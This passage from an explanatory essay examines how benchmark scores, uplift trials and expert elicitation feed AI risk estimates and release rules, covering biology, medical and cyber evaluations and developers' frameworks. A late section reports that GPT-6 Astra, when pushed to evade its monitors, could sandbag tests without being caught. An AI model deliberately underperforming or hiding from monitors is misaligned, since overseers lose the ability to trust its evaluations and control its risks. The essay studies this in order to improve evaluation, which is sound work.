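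The trial's interval includes a moderate reduction in novices' success rate in the laboratory, no effect, and a doubling, so the trial shows neither that AI gives a 1.4-fold uplift nor that it doesn't help. Hong and colleagues chose this analysis after they knew that few people had finished the tasks, which makes it weaker evidence than a planned one. It still suggests that a very large effect, such as a fivefold increase, is unlikely for these models and participants.

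Participants' progress through the tasks is some evidence that the models may have helped. The researchers divided four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, and at 21 of those steps, a larger share of the group with models than of the other group had completed the step. This is weaker evidence than 21 wins in 22 independent tests, because people had to complete the earlier steps to reach the later ones, so a small early lead could carry through to every later step.

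### Bad advice or unskilled hands?

One explanation for the result is that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, skill that people acquire only through practice. If so, better models might not help novices much. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak, Admans and colleagues, 2026) checked this explanation against the participants' conversations and notebooks.

One task first required people to work out which of the supplied materials to use, which they could do entirely on a computer. In the original analysis, 56 of the 60 people with models who got as far as requesting materials had asked for the right ones. Only 12 went on to complete the task, so most seemed to have failed at the practical work.

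But many of the 56 had asked for several materials, only some of which were right. According to the notebooks, 27 of the 60 used the wrong materials in their final attempt, and another four used the right materials with the wrong method. The other 29 could have succeeded. The 12 successes are 21% of 56 but 41% of 29, so the practical work may have been a smaller obstacle than it first appeared.

The 41% could be too high as a success rate for novices in general, since people who made the right choice may also have been more careful in the laboratory. Still, many participants failed before their practical skill could matter, and the models often gave incorrect advice. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly written questions better. The researchers expect that a new trial could show more uplift.

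### Counting harm among 9,691 patients

Neither the UK medical trial nor the biology studies measured injury. To do that, researchers have to follow people long enough to see what happens to them. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) did this at 16 clinics in Kenya.

The patients there mostly see clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma instead of a medical degree. The researchers randomly gave 52 of them an assistant based on GPT-4o, which read their notes during each consultation and warned them of possible mistakes. Another 51 used the same record system without the assistant. Staff who didn't know which group each patient was in phoned the patients 3 and 14 days later. A panel of doctors, who also didn't know the groups, then decided which patients had a treatment failure, such as unresolved symptoms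 that brought them back to a clinic, a missed diagnosis or death.

Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients in the group with the assistant (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 in the group without it (2.0%). These raw rates are slightly misleading because the trial randomized clinicians rather than patients, and some clinics contributed many more patients to one group. One clinic had 329 patients with the assistant and 24 without. After adjusting for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 0.77 times as high with the assistant (95% interval 0.55 to 1.08). The effect was probably between 13 fewer failures and one more per 1,000 patients.

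Experts reviewed the notes from 2,000 consultations. With the assistant, the odds of an appropriate diagnosis were 1.74 times as high, and the odds of an appropriate treatment plan were 1.71 times as high. Judged only by the notes, the assistant would have looked like a success, but the trial didn't show that patients recovered more often. Many patients with minor illnesses get better whatever a clinician writes down, so better notes may have little effect on recovery within 14 days.

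The trial also shows that clinicians may not follow a model's advice. Experts reviewed 1,000 pieces of advice that the assistant gave when it had flagged a critical concern, and judged 42 of them (4.2%) at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. This advice did not necessarily harm patients, because clinicians could reject it. Of the 1,000 pieces of advice, clinicians followed 195 fully, 573 partly and 232 not at all. The experts thought 716 of these decisions were unjustified, so the clinicians must often have disregarded good advice. A test of the assistant alone would not show how often clinicians protect patients from bad advice or fail to act on good advice.

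Severe harm was too rare for the trial to show whether the assistant affected it. Fourteen patients in the group with the assistant died or went into hospital, compared with 17 in the other group. The reviewers didn't attribute any of these events to the assistant. But by the formula above, detecting a difference between 0.4% and 0.3% would take about 55,000 patients in each group, and more after allowing for similarities among patients of the same clinician. Agweyu and colleagues cite simulations that also suggested a trial would need more than 100,000 patients. They call the assistance safe in their summary, but acknowledge later in the paper that the absence of a difference doesn't establish that it is safe.

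Researchers cannot ethically run this kind of trial for deliberate misuse, because they would have to recruit people to attack others and count the victims. Instead, they have to measure success at harmless tasks that resemble parts of an attack, then use the results to reason about real attacks.

### Would newer models and trained users do better?

All these trials used models that are now old. The UK participants talked to chatbots from 2024, and the Kenyan assistant and the laboratory trial used models from 2025. Most participants also had little practice in using models effectively. A developer could reasonably object that the results are weak evidence of what a skilled user could do with a 2026 model.

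The objection is strongest for the laboratory trial. The models there made factual mistakes that newer ones avoid, so a better model could help even if users behaved the same way. The objection is weaker for naming conditions in the medical trial, because the models could already do this in 94.9% of cases when given the full scenario. Extra knowledge could add at most about five percentage points. A newer model might still help by asking better questions and explaining its suggestions more clearly, but exam scores can't confirm that prediction about conversations. The models had more room to improve at choosing a course of action, which they got right only 56.3% of the time.

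Whether the users' lack of skill is a flaw in a trial depends on what the trial is meant to show. A company that offers medical advice to the public will have untrained users, so a trial with trained ones would give too favourable a result. The main risk of misuse, however, may come from a few determined people who are willing to practise for months. Participants in the laboratory trial had only four hours of training, and 40% of those with models never uploaded an image, although a photograph can help a model identify what has gone wrong. People who used the models more weren't clearly more successful at the one task where the researchers could check this, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out a benefit from practice.

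The laboratory trial could also have overestimated what novices can do, because participants had a fully equipped laboratory, didn't have to obtain materials, and never had to combine the separate tasks into one continuous procedure. The trial's results are therefore neither an upper nor a lower limit on uplift outside the laboratory.

Trials this long will always have the problem that newer models come out before the results do. Four leading models came out while the laboratory trial was running, and Hong and colleagues published the results six months after it ended. Running more trials is also difficult because this one took four people more than a year, and few teams have the necessary experience. Money isn't the main obstacle, according to METR. The trial cost $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $0.4 million for creating the Virology Capabilities Test and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench,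 another biology benchmark.

METR's article proposes running such trials about twice a year and using benchmarks to assess the models released in between. This would require evidence that uplift rises with benchmark scores. The laboratory trial provides one estimate of uplift, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Developers would need several more trials, with stronger models and more participants, before they could use a biology score to predict how much a new model will help a novice.

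## Can a score be converted into an estimate of risk?

Even without more trials, the hypothetical developer could make a rough estimate of the harm its chatbot will do by multiplying five factors:

expected harm per year = N × r × u × h × s

N is the number of requests users send in a year, r is the share that ask for harmful help, and u is the unsafe rate on those requests. The fourth factor, h, is the chance that an unsafe response leads to harm that wouldn't have happened otherwise, so it depends on uplift. The last, s, is the average severity of that harm, here in dollars.

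The developer's benchmark informs only u. The other numbers in this table are invented.

| Factor | Middle estimate | Could be wrong by a factor of | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| N, requests per year | 100 million | 1 (known) | Company records |
| r, share asking for harmful help | 0.1% | 3 | A small sample of conversations |
| u, unsafe rate | 5% | 1.5 | The benchmark |
| h, chance that an unsafe response leads to harm | 1 in 10,000 | 10 | A guess |
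| s, severity | $100,000 | 10 | A guess |

The middle estimates give 100,000 harmful requests, 5,000 unsafe responses and one harmful event every two years, at an average cost of $50,000 a year. To find how far off this could be, suppose that the errors are independent and that each range is a 95% interval on a logarithmic scale. The overall factor F then follows from the factors f in the table:

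log F = √[(log f₁)² + (log f₂)² + …]

F is about 32, so the cost could be anywhere from $1,600 to $1.6 million. If the developer ran enough prompts to know u exactly, F would fall only to 31. A study that narrowed the range for h from a factor of 10 to a factor of 3 would lower F to about 17.

The uncertainty factor of 1.5 for u is also optimistic, because it covers only chance variation in which 400 prompts were in the test. If the test prompts are much harder to refuse than users' requests, u will be too high, and the whole estimate will be too high by the same proportion.

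Some published figures have "risk" in their name but leave out most of these factors. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026) grades AI companies on "systemic risk". For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, xAI gets a B− for a score of 65.4, the average of 95.5 on HarmBench and 35.4 on SOSBench, which tests models with requests for help specific enough to be useful in practice. The grade includes no estimate of how many people ask such questions or what they could do with the answers.

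### Weighting by how often people ask

Yu and colleagues propose adding one of the missing factors, the prevalence of each kind of request:

calibrated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × prevalence

In the notation above, this is u × r. The paper's example is Claude 3 Haiku, a model from March 2024. The refusal rates come from AIR 2024, a benchmark based on government regulations and company policies, and the prevalences from WildChat. The last two columns show answered requests per 100,000 messages.

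| Category | Refusal rate | Prevalence | Published result | Recalculated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 0.05% | 1 | 1.1 |
| Hate or toxicity | 95.1% | 0.14% | 7 | 6.9 |
| Violence or extremism | 80.6% | 0.79% | 1,150 | 153 |
| Sexual content | 84.8% | 5.93% | 120 | 901 |

The published results for violence and sexual content don't match the inputs listed beside them, which give about 1.5 × 10⁻³ for violence and 9.0 × 10⁻³ for sexual content. An appendix to the paper lists the two refusal rates the other way round, and those rates give about 120 for violence and 1,150 for sexual content. The main table therefore seems to have swapped both the refusal rates and the results. With either set of refusal rates, the model answers sexual requests six to ten times as often as violent ones, but the published results suggest the reverse.

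The mistake doesn't change the general point. The four refusal rates look fairly similar, but the estimated frequencies range from about one in 100,000 to about one in 100.

OpenAI's figures for GPT-5.4 allow a rough check of the method. Multiplying the model's unsafe rates on Challenging Prompts by the WildChat prevalences predicts 397 cases of sexual content per 100,000 replies, 134 of violence and 8 of hate. The real rates were 110, 14 and 39. Without weighting, the test scores were too high by factors of about 60 to 1,200. With weighting, the predictions were off by factors of about 4 to 10, and violence was predicted to be more common than hate when it was actually less common. This is a large improvement, considering that the categories don't match exactly and the WildChat messages are much older than GPT-5.4. Much of the remaining error may come from the difficulty of the test prompts.

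The result estimates how often requests are answered, not how often harm follows. It also overstates the number of answers, because AIR 2024 has a middle grade for ambiguous responses, and subtracting the refusal rate from 1 counts them all as answers. Many of the sexual requests may be for fiction that hurts nobody, while a single bad answer about self-harm could contribute to a death.

Including the number of users can also change how two companies compare. Yu and colleagues tested how models respond to American teenagers in crisis. In scenarios involving a suicide attempt with injury, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 each gave inadequate responses 12.5% of the time. But the estimated "burden" of potential harm was about 14 times as high for GPT-5.6 Sol, mainly because the researchers assumed that ChatGPT had 59% of the relevant use and Claude 3%. A public health agency could use that burden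 estimate to decide which company to approach first, but it shouldn't influence a parent choosing between the two chatbots.

### How much worse is one harm than another?

An estimate based on average severity can miss most of the risk. Suppose that 1% of the developer's 100,000 harmful requests could lead to a loss of $10 million each, and the rest to a loss of $100 each. The average is still about $100,000. With an unsafe rate of 5%, the expected harm is $50 a year if all 5,000 unsafe responses are to minor requests, but about $1 million a year if the model answers all 1,000 serious requests and 4,000 minor ones.

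The developer should therefore calculate the product separately for each kind of harm and add the results. This requires a severity for each kind, which benchmarks seldom provide. Yu and colleagues found that only 36 of 210 safety benchmarks distinguish between levels of severity, and only 14 of those 36 give a principled justification for the levels.

Even a well-justified scale may not be suitable for multiplication. On a scale from 1 to 5, a harm at level 4 is worse than one at level 2, but not necessarily twice as bad. For their test on teenagers, Yu and colleagues used experts' judgements to convert the levels of a clinical scale, 0 to 3, into 0, 0.1, 0.4 and 1. One case at the top level therefore counts as much as ten at level 1, and a different conversion would give a different total.

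Clear descriptions help people mean the same thing by a level of harm. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, described each level in terms of physical harm, damage to infrastructure, financial loss and intangible harms such as violations of rights. But someone still has to decide how large a financial loss would be as bad as a given violation of rights.

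Money avoids the problem of unequal steps, but it introduces another. Yu and colleagues estimated what copyright violations by GPT-4 Turbo might cost a platform with 1,000 daily users:

0.6% failure rate × 1% prevalence × 0.2% chance of legal action × 3.65 million requests × $31,591 per award ≈ $14,000 a year

The estimate is rounded to $10,000 and presented as an illustration. For prevalence, it uses the share of WildChat messages that follow known jailbreak patterns on any subject, because nobody knows how many concern copyright. It uses the ratio of American copyright lawsuits to takedown notices as the chance of legal action.

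The award of $31,591 is an average on a logarithmic scale, which is close to a typical award. Calculating expected harm requires the ordinary average, which a few very large awards can raise far above that. If awards follow a log-normal distribution with the spread that Yu and colleagues report, the ordinary average is about $400,000 and the expected cost is about $180,000 a year, 13 times the estimate based on $31,591.

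### What does a hacking score say about crime?

Tests of dangerous ability are harder to convert, because nobody has records of what criminals would do with a better model. SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management, has tried asking experts. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot study of a scenario in which a criminal group breaks into a large company through targeted emails and installs malware. The researchers split the scenario into six parts: the number of such groups, how often each one attacks, the chance of success at each of three successive stages, and the damage.

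The pilot covered only the stage of creating and installing the malware. Professional forecasters had estimated that a group would succeed at this 25% of the time without AI. The experts then looked at five of the 40 hacking exercises in Cybench. The fastest human teams had taken between 7 minutes and 5.5 hours to solve these five. For each exercise, the experts estimated the group's chance of success if that exercise were the hardest its AI model could solve.

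Seven experts completed the task in two discussion groups, but Murray and colleagues removed the answers of two who had misunderstood the question. For the hardest exercise, the three remaining experts in one group estimated 70%, 70% and 75%, while the two in the other both estimated 38%. The average was 58%, far from all five estimates. According to the published summary, success would rise from 25% to between 30% and 35% with the models of the time, and to between 40% and 65% with a model that had mastered Cybench.

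The first group thought that many criminals have limited skills, so a model able to solve such difficult puzzles would help them a lot. The second thought that real malware development involves many connected problems, so solving isolated puzzles is weak evidence of the ability to do it. The groups disagreed about the extrapolation inference, and asking more experts the same question wouldn't resolve that. The members of each group had also heard each other's reasons, and one member of the first group raised an estimate from 40% to 55% after a discussion, so the five answers aren't independent.

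### From one stage to a whole attack

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, extended the method to nine complete scenarios, from an amateur who diverts invoice payments to a state agency that steals weapons designs. They calculate the expected damage in each scenario by multiplying the number of attackers, the attempts per attacker, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage per success. They calculate the chance of success by multiplying the chances of completing each necessary step, such as getting into a network and moving through it.

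The researchers first estimated these factors for a world without useful AI, drawing on past incidents and data from police and security companies. Experts then saw tasks from Cybench or from BountyBench, which uses real software flaws. For each factor, the experts gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and how confident they were that the true value lay in that range.

A Monte Carlo simulation combined the answers. It repeatedly picked an expert at random, drew a value for each factor from that expert's ranges and multiplied the values to get a yearly loss. The results show how the possible losses are distributed. Because the factors are multiplied, moderate changes in each can have a large combined effect. If AI raised each of the four main factors by half, the yearly loss would be about five times as high. Errors compound in the same way, so experts who overestimated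 each factor by half would produce an estimate about five times too high.

Murray and colleagues approached 43 experts, and nine took part. The nine covered only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized companies, which alone required 50 estimates from each person. One expert gave a value three times lower than the baseline for a world without AI, and another gave the same answer for every level of difficulty. For the remaining scenarios, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five different cybersecurity experts. Both panels covered the ransomware scenario, where the human experts predicted much larger increases in risk than the simulated ones did, sometimes more than ten times larger. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) focuses on how to evaluate simulated panels.

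With the AI available in late 2025, the estimated risk rose in seven of the nine scenarios. It fell for state espionage and for ransomware attacks on large companies. According to the simulated experts, AI tools might slow these attackers down, but the simulated experts' estimates also had narrower ranges than the baseline. The narrower ranges left out some of the very large losses that raise an average, which may account for part of the apparent fall.

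The largest increase was for the amateur who diverts invoices. The simulated experts attributed it to AI's ability to write personalised emails, which neither benchmark tests, so this estimate seems to be based more on what they already believed about AI than on the scores. Murray and colleagues advise readers not to use their exact numbers for decisions.

### What changed in 2026?

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) excluded Cybench because it had quickly become too easy, with models solving about 93% of the exercises. The paper relied mainly on a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to attack. Claude Mythos Preview completed the attack in six of ten attempts and GPT-5.5 in two of ten. None of the earlier models listed in the paper had completed it.

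To convert this into money, Anterola and colleagues assumed that cybercrime without AI costs $500 billion a year, based on an estimate with a 90% interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion. Losses reported to the FBI in 2024 came to only $16.6 billion. Their central figures imply that giving the public access to a model like Mythos Preview would add about $67 billion a year to the cost of cybercrime. That result is proportional to the $500 billion baseline, so the baseline's 90% interval alone would give a range of about $13 billion to $133 billion. They also assumed values for the number of extra attacks, the attacks' chances of success and the effect of restricting access, and they call these values illustrative. They found the evidence on biological weapons too thin to calculate a figure.

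*Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026) starts with a hypothetical uplift study instead of a benchmark score. Halstead and Righetti asked experts and experienced forecasters to suppose that AI enabled 25% of moderately skilled hackers to develop an "elite exploit" within three months. An elite exploit can take control of computers running common software, and spread between them, without anyone clicking on anything. Such tools made possible the 2017 WannaCry and NotPetya attacks, which Halstead and Righetti estimate cost about $1 billion and $10 billion respectively.

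Each round of the survey had 17 to 21 respondents. In the resulting risk model, the extra damage came to roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year. When respondents estimated the overall risk directly, their answers implied an increase of about three to five times. Starting from an uplift study avoids guessing what a puzzle score means for a criminal's skill, but it requires running the study. The median expert expected AI to reach this level in 2031 and the median forecaster in 2029. Halstead and Righetti now think both dates look too late.

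### Checkable guesses or false precision?

Supporters of these estimates argue that explicit numbers show experts exactly where they disagree. SaferAI's pilot, for example, traced a wide spread of estimates to one question about whether puzzles resemble real attacks. A forecast that damage will rise tenfold can also be proved wrong, which is almost impossible with a warning that AI will "significantly" help criminals.

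Checking the totals is harder. The baseline for cybercrime is anywhere from $100 billion to $1 trillion, so it could double without the change being clear from two separate estimates. Repeating the same survey every year would give researchers a better chance, since a constant bias would not hide the trend. They would still have to separate the effect of AI from changes in defences and in criminals' behaviour.

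Critics worry that multiplying guesses produces a figure that looks more scientific than it is. Yu and colleagues cite Roel Dobbe, who argues that this kind of risk assessment may not suit AI because failures arise from interactions among people, institutions and software. They reply that failures in nuclear power and aviation arise the same way, and engineers there still use such estimates to compare orders of magnitude and find the largest sources of risk, then add safety margins. This comparison is only partly reassuring, because engineers can look up how often a type of valve fails, while no similar record exists of how often criminals succeed with a particular model.

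Another objection is that using benchmark scores may make the estimates worse. A commenter on *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, SaferAI's post about its method, guesses that experts would do better if researchers told them everything a model can do and asked directly about the yearly damage. Krys, a co-author of the nine-scenario study, doubts that a coarser approach would do better, but concedes that the risk models' biggest drawback for now is probably that they are "static". A static model can't show how attackers and defenders will react after the first major attack.

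Asking respondents for a direct estimate as well as a scenario-based one is a reasonable precaution, because the direct estimate can include routes to harm that the scenario left out. Halstead and Righetti used both methods and got broadly similar answers. However, the respondents had all read an earlier version of the same report, which makes their agreement weaker evidence.

The precision needed depends on the decision. If the hypothetical developer expects its chatbot to bring benefits worth $10 million a year, it doesn't matter much whether the harm is $1,600 or $1.6 million. If the expected benefits are $100,000, the developer can't tell from the estimate whether the benefits outweigh the harm.

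### What data could replace the guesses?

Most of the useful data would come from outside the benchmark.

| Factor | Data that could improve the estimate |
|---|---|
| Number of uses and share of harmful requests | Usage records and random samples of conversations, sorted by topic |
| Unsafe rate in use | Human labels for a random sample of real replies |
| Chance that a response leads to harm | Randomised uplift studies and follow-up of users |
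| Severity | Medical records, insurance claims, court awards and incident reports |
| Attackers' access to the model | Tests of how often people get past identity checks, monitoring and refusals |

Developers already hold much of the data for the first two rows, although privacy rules may limit how they use it. The last row matters because SaferAI's estimates assume that criminals have full access to a model's abilities. Anterola and colleagues want auditors to measure how well restrictions work, including how often identity checks approve people they should reject and how often attackers take over approved accounts.

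One of the biggest gaps in cybercrime data is information about failed attacks. Murray and colleagues point out that attackers mostly publicise their successes, while companies often keep quiet about attacks and can't report the ones they never noticed. Without a count of failed attempts, researchers can't calculate how often attacks succeed today, so they have no reliable baseline for measuring what AI adds.

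## When does a score justify releasing or withholding a model?

Even a perfect prediction of a chatbot's effects wouldn't settle whether to release it, because the developer would still have to judge how much each outcome matters and what else it could do. Suppose the hypothetical developer knew for certain that its chatbot would contribute to three deaths a year and prevent five. The people who died wouldn't be the people it saved, and another month of work on the filters might prevent two of the three deaths.

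Release rules contain value judgements even when they look technical. The *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI's policy for its most dangerous models, covers "severe harm", defined as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. A model expected to contribute to 100 deaths would fall below that threshold, although OpenAI says its other safeguards cover lesser harms. Testing cannot determine whether the threshold should be thousands of deaths or hundreds.

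### A pass that doesn't justify release

Real predictions are uncertain, so a developer must also consider what each kind of mistake would cost. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that its new model is dangerous. It has a test that flags 90% of dangerous models and clears 95% of safe ones. These are the expected results for 1,000 models like this one:

| | Dangerous | Safe | Total |
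|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 45 | 135 |
| Passed | 10 | 855 | 865 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

If the model passes, the chance that it is dangerous falls from 10% to about 1.2% (10 ÷ 865). If the test flags it, the chance rises to about 67% (90 ÷ 135).

Whether 1.2% is low enough depends on the costs. Let p be the chance that the model is dangerous, R the cost of wrongly releasing it and W the cost of wrongly withholding it. Releasing has the lower expected cost when p × R is less than (1 − p) × W, which means:

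p < W ÷ (R + W)

If wrongly releasing the model is 99 times as bad as wrongly withholding it, the developer should release it only if the chance that it is dangerous is below 1%. The model passed a fairly accurate test, but that chance is still above 1%, so the developer should withhold it.

A small change in either assumption would reverse the decision. Someone who started with an 8% chance of danger would lower it to 0.9% after the model passed, and would release it. Someone who thought a wrongful release was only 80 times as bad as wrongly withholding the model would release it too. So two people can agree about the test and its result but disagree about the release. The developer may also favour a lower ratio than the public would, because it earns the revenue and other people suffer most of the harm.

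The test's accuracy is also hard to establish. Showing that a test catches 90% of dangerous models requires trying it on models already known to be dangerous, and few exist.

In this example the test can't affect the decision. The chance of danger is above 1% before the test and after either result, so the developer would always withhold the model. The test becomes useful if the developer has another option, such as a limited release to customers whose identity it has checked. The losses below are in multiples of W, and those for the limited release are invented.

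| Option | Cost if dangerous | Cost if safe | Expected cost after a pass | Expected cost after a flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release to everyone | 99 | 0 | 1.14 | 66.0 |
| Limited release | 10 | 0.3 | 0.41 | 6.8 |
| Withhold | 0 | 1 | 0.99 | 0.33 |

The developer should now choose a limited release if the model passes the test and withhold the model if the test flags it. Without the test, withholding would be the best option, with an expected loss of 0.9. Using the test reduces the expected loss to about 0.4.

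### Showing that a model can do something

Some tests are much better at detecting danger than at excluding it. In a recent example, the UK AI Security Institute tested two OpenAI models on Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. According to the institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), both models broke in during every completed run without human help, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

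Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. The institute had spent five months building the network with the security company SpecterOps and expected it to resist the models for much longer.

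A model can't break into a well-protected network 12 times out of 12 by luck, so the result is strong evidence of ability. Even one success would have been hard to explain any other way if the test was sound. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. The test shows that the model can compromise an unwatched network from that starting point. Another test is needed to show whether it could do so without the head start or with defenders trying to stop it.

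The institute had also turned off the models' cyber safeguards. That was the right way to find out what the models can do, but the result doesn't show what a member of the public could do with the released version.

### Showing that a model can't

GPT-5.6 Sol's failures are harder to interpret. A model can fail a test because it lacks the ability, but also because it had too few attempts, lacked a tool, refused, or failed on purpose.

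The number of attempts matters because an attacker can keep trying. A model that succeeds in 3% of runs has a 74% chance of failing all ten test runs (0.97¹⁰). An attacker who makes 100 attempts with the same model has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

Getting a model to show its full ability is called elicitation, and poor elicitation can make a model look far weaker than it is. Stein-Perlman collected several examples in *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims* (2025). When outside researchers repeated some of Meta's hacking tests with better elicitation, the score on one set rose from 5% to 100%. Google DeepMind recalculated its result on a test of AI research after allowing the model several attempts, and the score rose from about 0.15 to about 0.72. According to Stein-Perlman, Meta's model didn't have dangerous hacking abilities, but Meta's tests couldn't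 have shown that.

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sets out what a developer must show to argue that a model is unable to cause a catastrophe. Experts first work out how someone could use the model to cause one, then design easier tasks that anyone following those plans would have to be able to do. The model must fail these tasks even after the developer trains it specifically to succeed at them. The developer must also show that this training reliably brings out hidden ability, that the model won't become more capable while in use, and that the experts are about as inventive as real attackers. Clymer and colleagues think the last condition is hard to meet, because outsiders will probably find better software to put around the model than the experts did.

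Sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms on a test, is a newer problem. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that when researchers pushed the model to evade its monitors, it could sandbag without being caught. Astra was following instructions, so the finding doesn't show that it sandbags unprompted. But a low score from Astra, even with no sign of sandbagging in its reasoning, would be weaker evidence of inability than the same score from a model that couldn't hide sandbagging.

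### How OpenAI came to rate Astra "Critical"

OpenAI's handling of GPT-6 Astra illustrates both kinds of evidence. Under OpenAI's framework, a model has "Critical" cyber capability if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a broad goal.

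In early August 2026, OpenAI's evaluations were not yet enough to show that Astra met this definition, but OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule this out. It then paused internal work with Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements. OpenAI acted without waiting for proof because it considered the probability of danger too high.

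The evidence was stronger by 1 September. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI also describes tests by experts in which Astra found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and used them to run commands on the computer running the browser. OpenAI concluded that Astra was Critical and released it two days later with additional safeguards.

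The UK institute's later result supports this rating, as the institute says, although one simulated network is a small sample of "well-protected targets". Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports another outside test, in which the model solved 39% of the "Hard" challenges in one set, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but none of the "Elite" ones. These failures show the limit of what Irregular's testers got the model to do. They don't cancel the successes elsewhere, because the definition of Critical doesn't require a model to succeed at everything.

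A Critical rating also doesn't settle whether to release the model, because OpenAI's rule is that its safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker who tried ten times would have a 59% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, and OpenAI adds other defences, including classifiers, monitoring and restricted access to the most advanced cyber abilities, but the calculation shows why a high refusal rate alone wouldn't have been enough.

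### What role do scores have in developers' rules?

Under its 2025 framework, OpenAI first runs automated tests, each with an "indicative threshold" set in advance. The results go to an internal Safety Advisory Group, which can decide whether the model has reached a capability level or ask for a "deep dive", such as expert attacks on the model or a laboratory study. If the model has reached a level, the group reviews a second report, on the safeguards, and makes a recommendation. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision, with oversight from a board committee.

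A score can therefore start this process but doesn't determine the outcome. The framework calls for "holistic judgment" of all the evidence and treats the result of any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what a model can do. To get closer to the model's full capability, OpenAI tests a version that rarely refuses, with the best available software.

The framework requires less caution about low scores. If the automated results stay below their thresholds, the group may conclude that the model lacks the capability and recommend nothing further. A deep dive could be most useful in this case, because poor elicitation would also produce a low score.

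*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, criticizes the framework for giving no details of the capability tests and not specifying the response to a Critical model. Under the framework, OpenAI was to halt further development until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level.

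Anthropic relies even less on fixed scores. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the first version of the company's policy committed it to pause development if a model was about to reach a new capability level and the required protections weren't ready. The current version, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), says that the company can't yet specify in much detail which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold. It calls for "a strong argument" that a given catastrophe is unlikely. Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report, which must explain whether the benefits of its models justify the risks. The chief executive and a designated safety officer decide whether the argument is good enough.

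Fixed thresholds are easier for outsiders to check than a company's judgement, and a company that announces one in advance can't quietly raise it after seeing the result. But a threshold stops being informative once the test becomes too easy for models, as Cybench did. Relying on judgement lets decision-makers consider new evidence, including evidence that the test was faulty, but it leaves the decision to people whose company gains from a release. Anthropic acknowledges that developers may have very different ideas of good risk assessment, and suggests that third parties should eventually decide which arguments are adequate.

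Both companies also let their decisions depend on competitors, so the same score could lead to a different decision depending on what other companies had released. OpenAI may relax its safeguards if another developer releases a comparably dangerous system with weaker ones, as long as this doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk and OpenAI discloses the change publicly. Anthropic no longer promises to meet its recommendations for the whole industry by itself, because a pause by one careful company could leave the least careful ones in the lead. Anthropic's board and an independent trust must approve any decision in which this kind of argument plays a major part.

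### The EU's rules

The EU's AI Act uses evidence of capability mainly to decide which duties a developer has, and a bad benchmark score doesn't automatically keep a model off the market. Benchmarks can help show that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk. The Act also presumes systemic risk if the model's training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, so a model can come under stricter rules before anyone has tested it. Those rules require the developer to evaluate the model, try to attack it, and assess and reduce the risks.

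The Code of Practice that accompanies the Act comes closer to a release rule. Companies that sign it agree to define measurable levels of risk in advance, say which risks they would accept, and leave a safety margin for error. They write these criteria themselves, and should go ahead with a model only if they judge the risks acceptable. OpenAI (2026) published a separate document in May explaining how its practices fit the code, and said that its own framework remained the foundation.

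Stanford HAI warns that regulation based on poor benchmarks could reassure people about unsafe systems or restrict safe ones. It recommends requiring developers to say which claims their evaluations support, and why the evaluations are valid evidence for those claims, before anyone uses an AI system in a critical field such as healthcare. A regulator would then at least know which inference to examine.

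### Do companies explain their conclusions?

Stein-Perlman argued in 2025 that companies reported scores and then declared their models safe without explaining how the scores supported that claim. OpenAI gave its o3 model four tests of biological knowledge and troubleshooting. The model did well on the first and matched or beat experts on the others, yet OpenAI concluded that it was only "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help with biological weapons. OpenAI didn't explain how it reached this conclusion or what score would have led to a different one.

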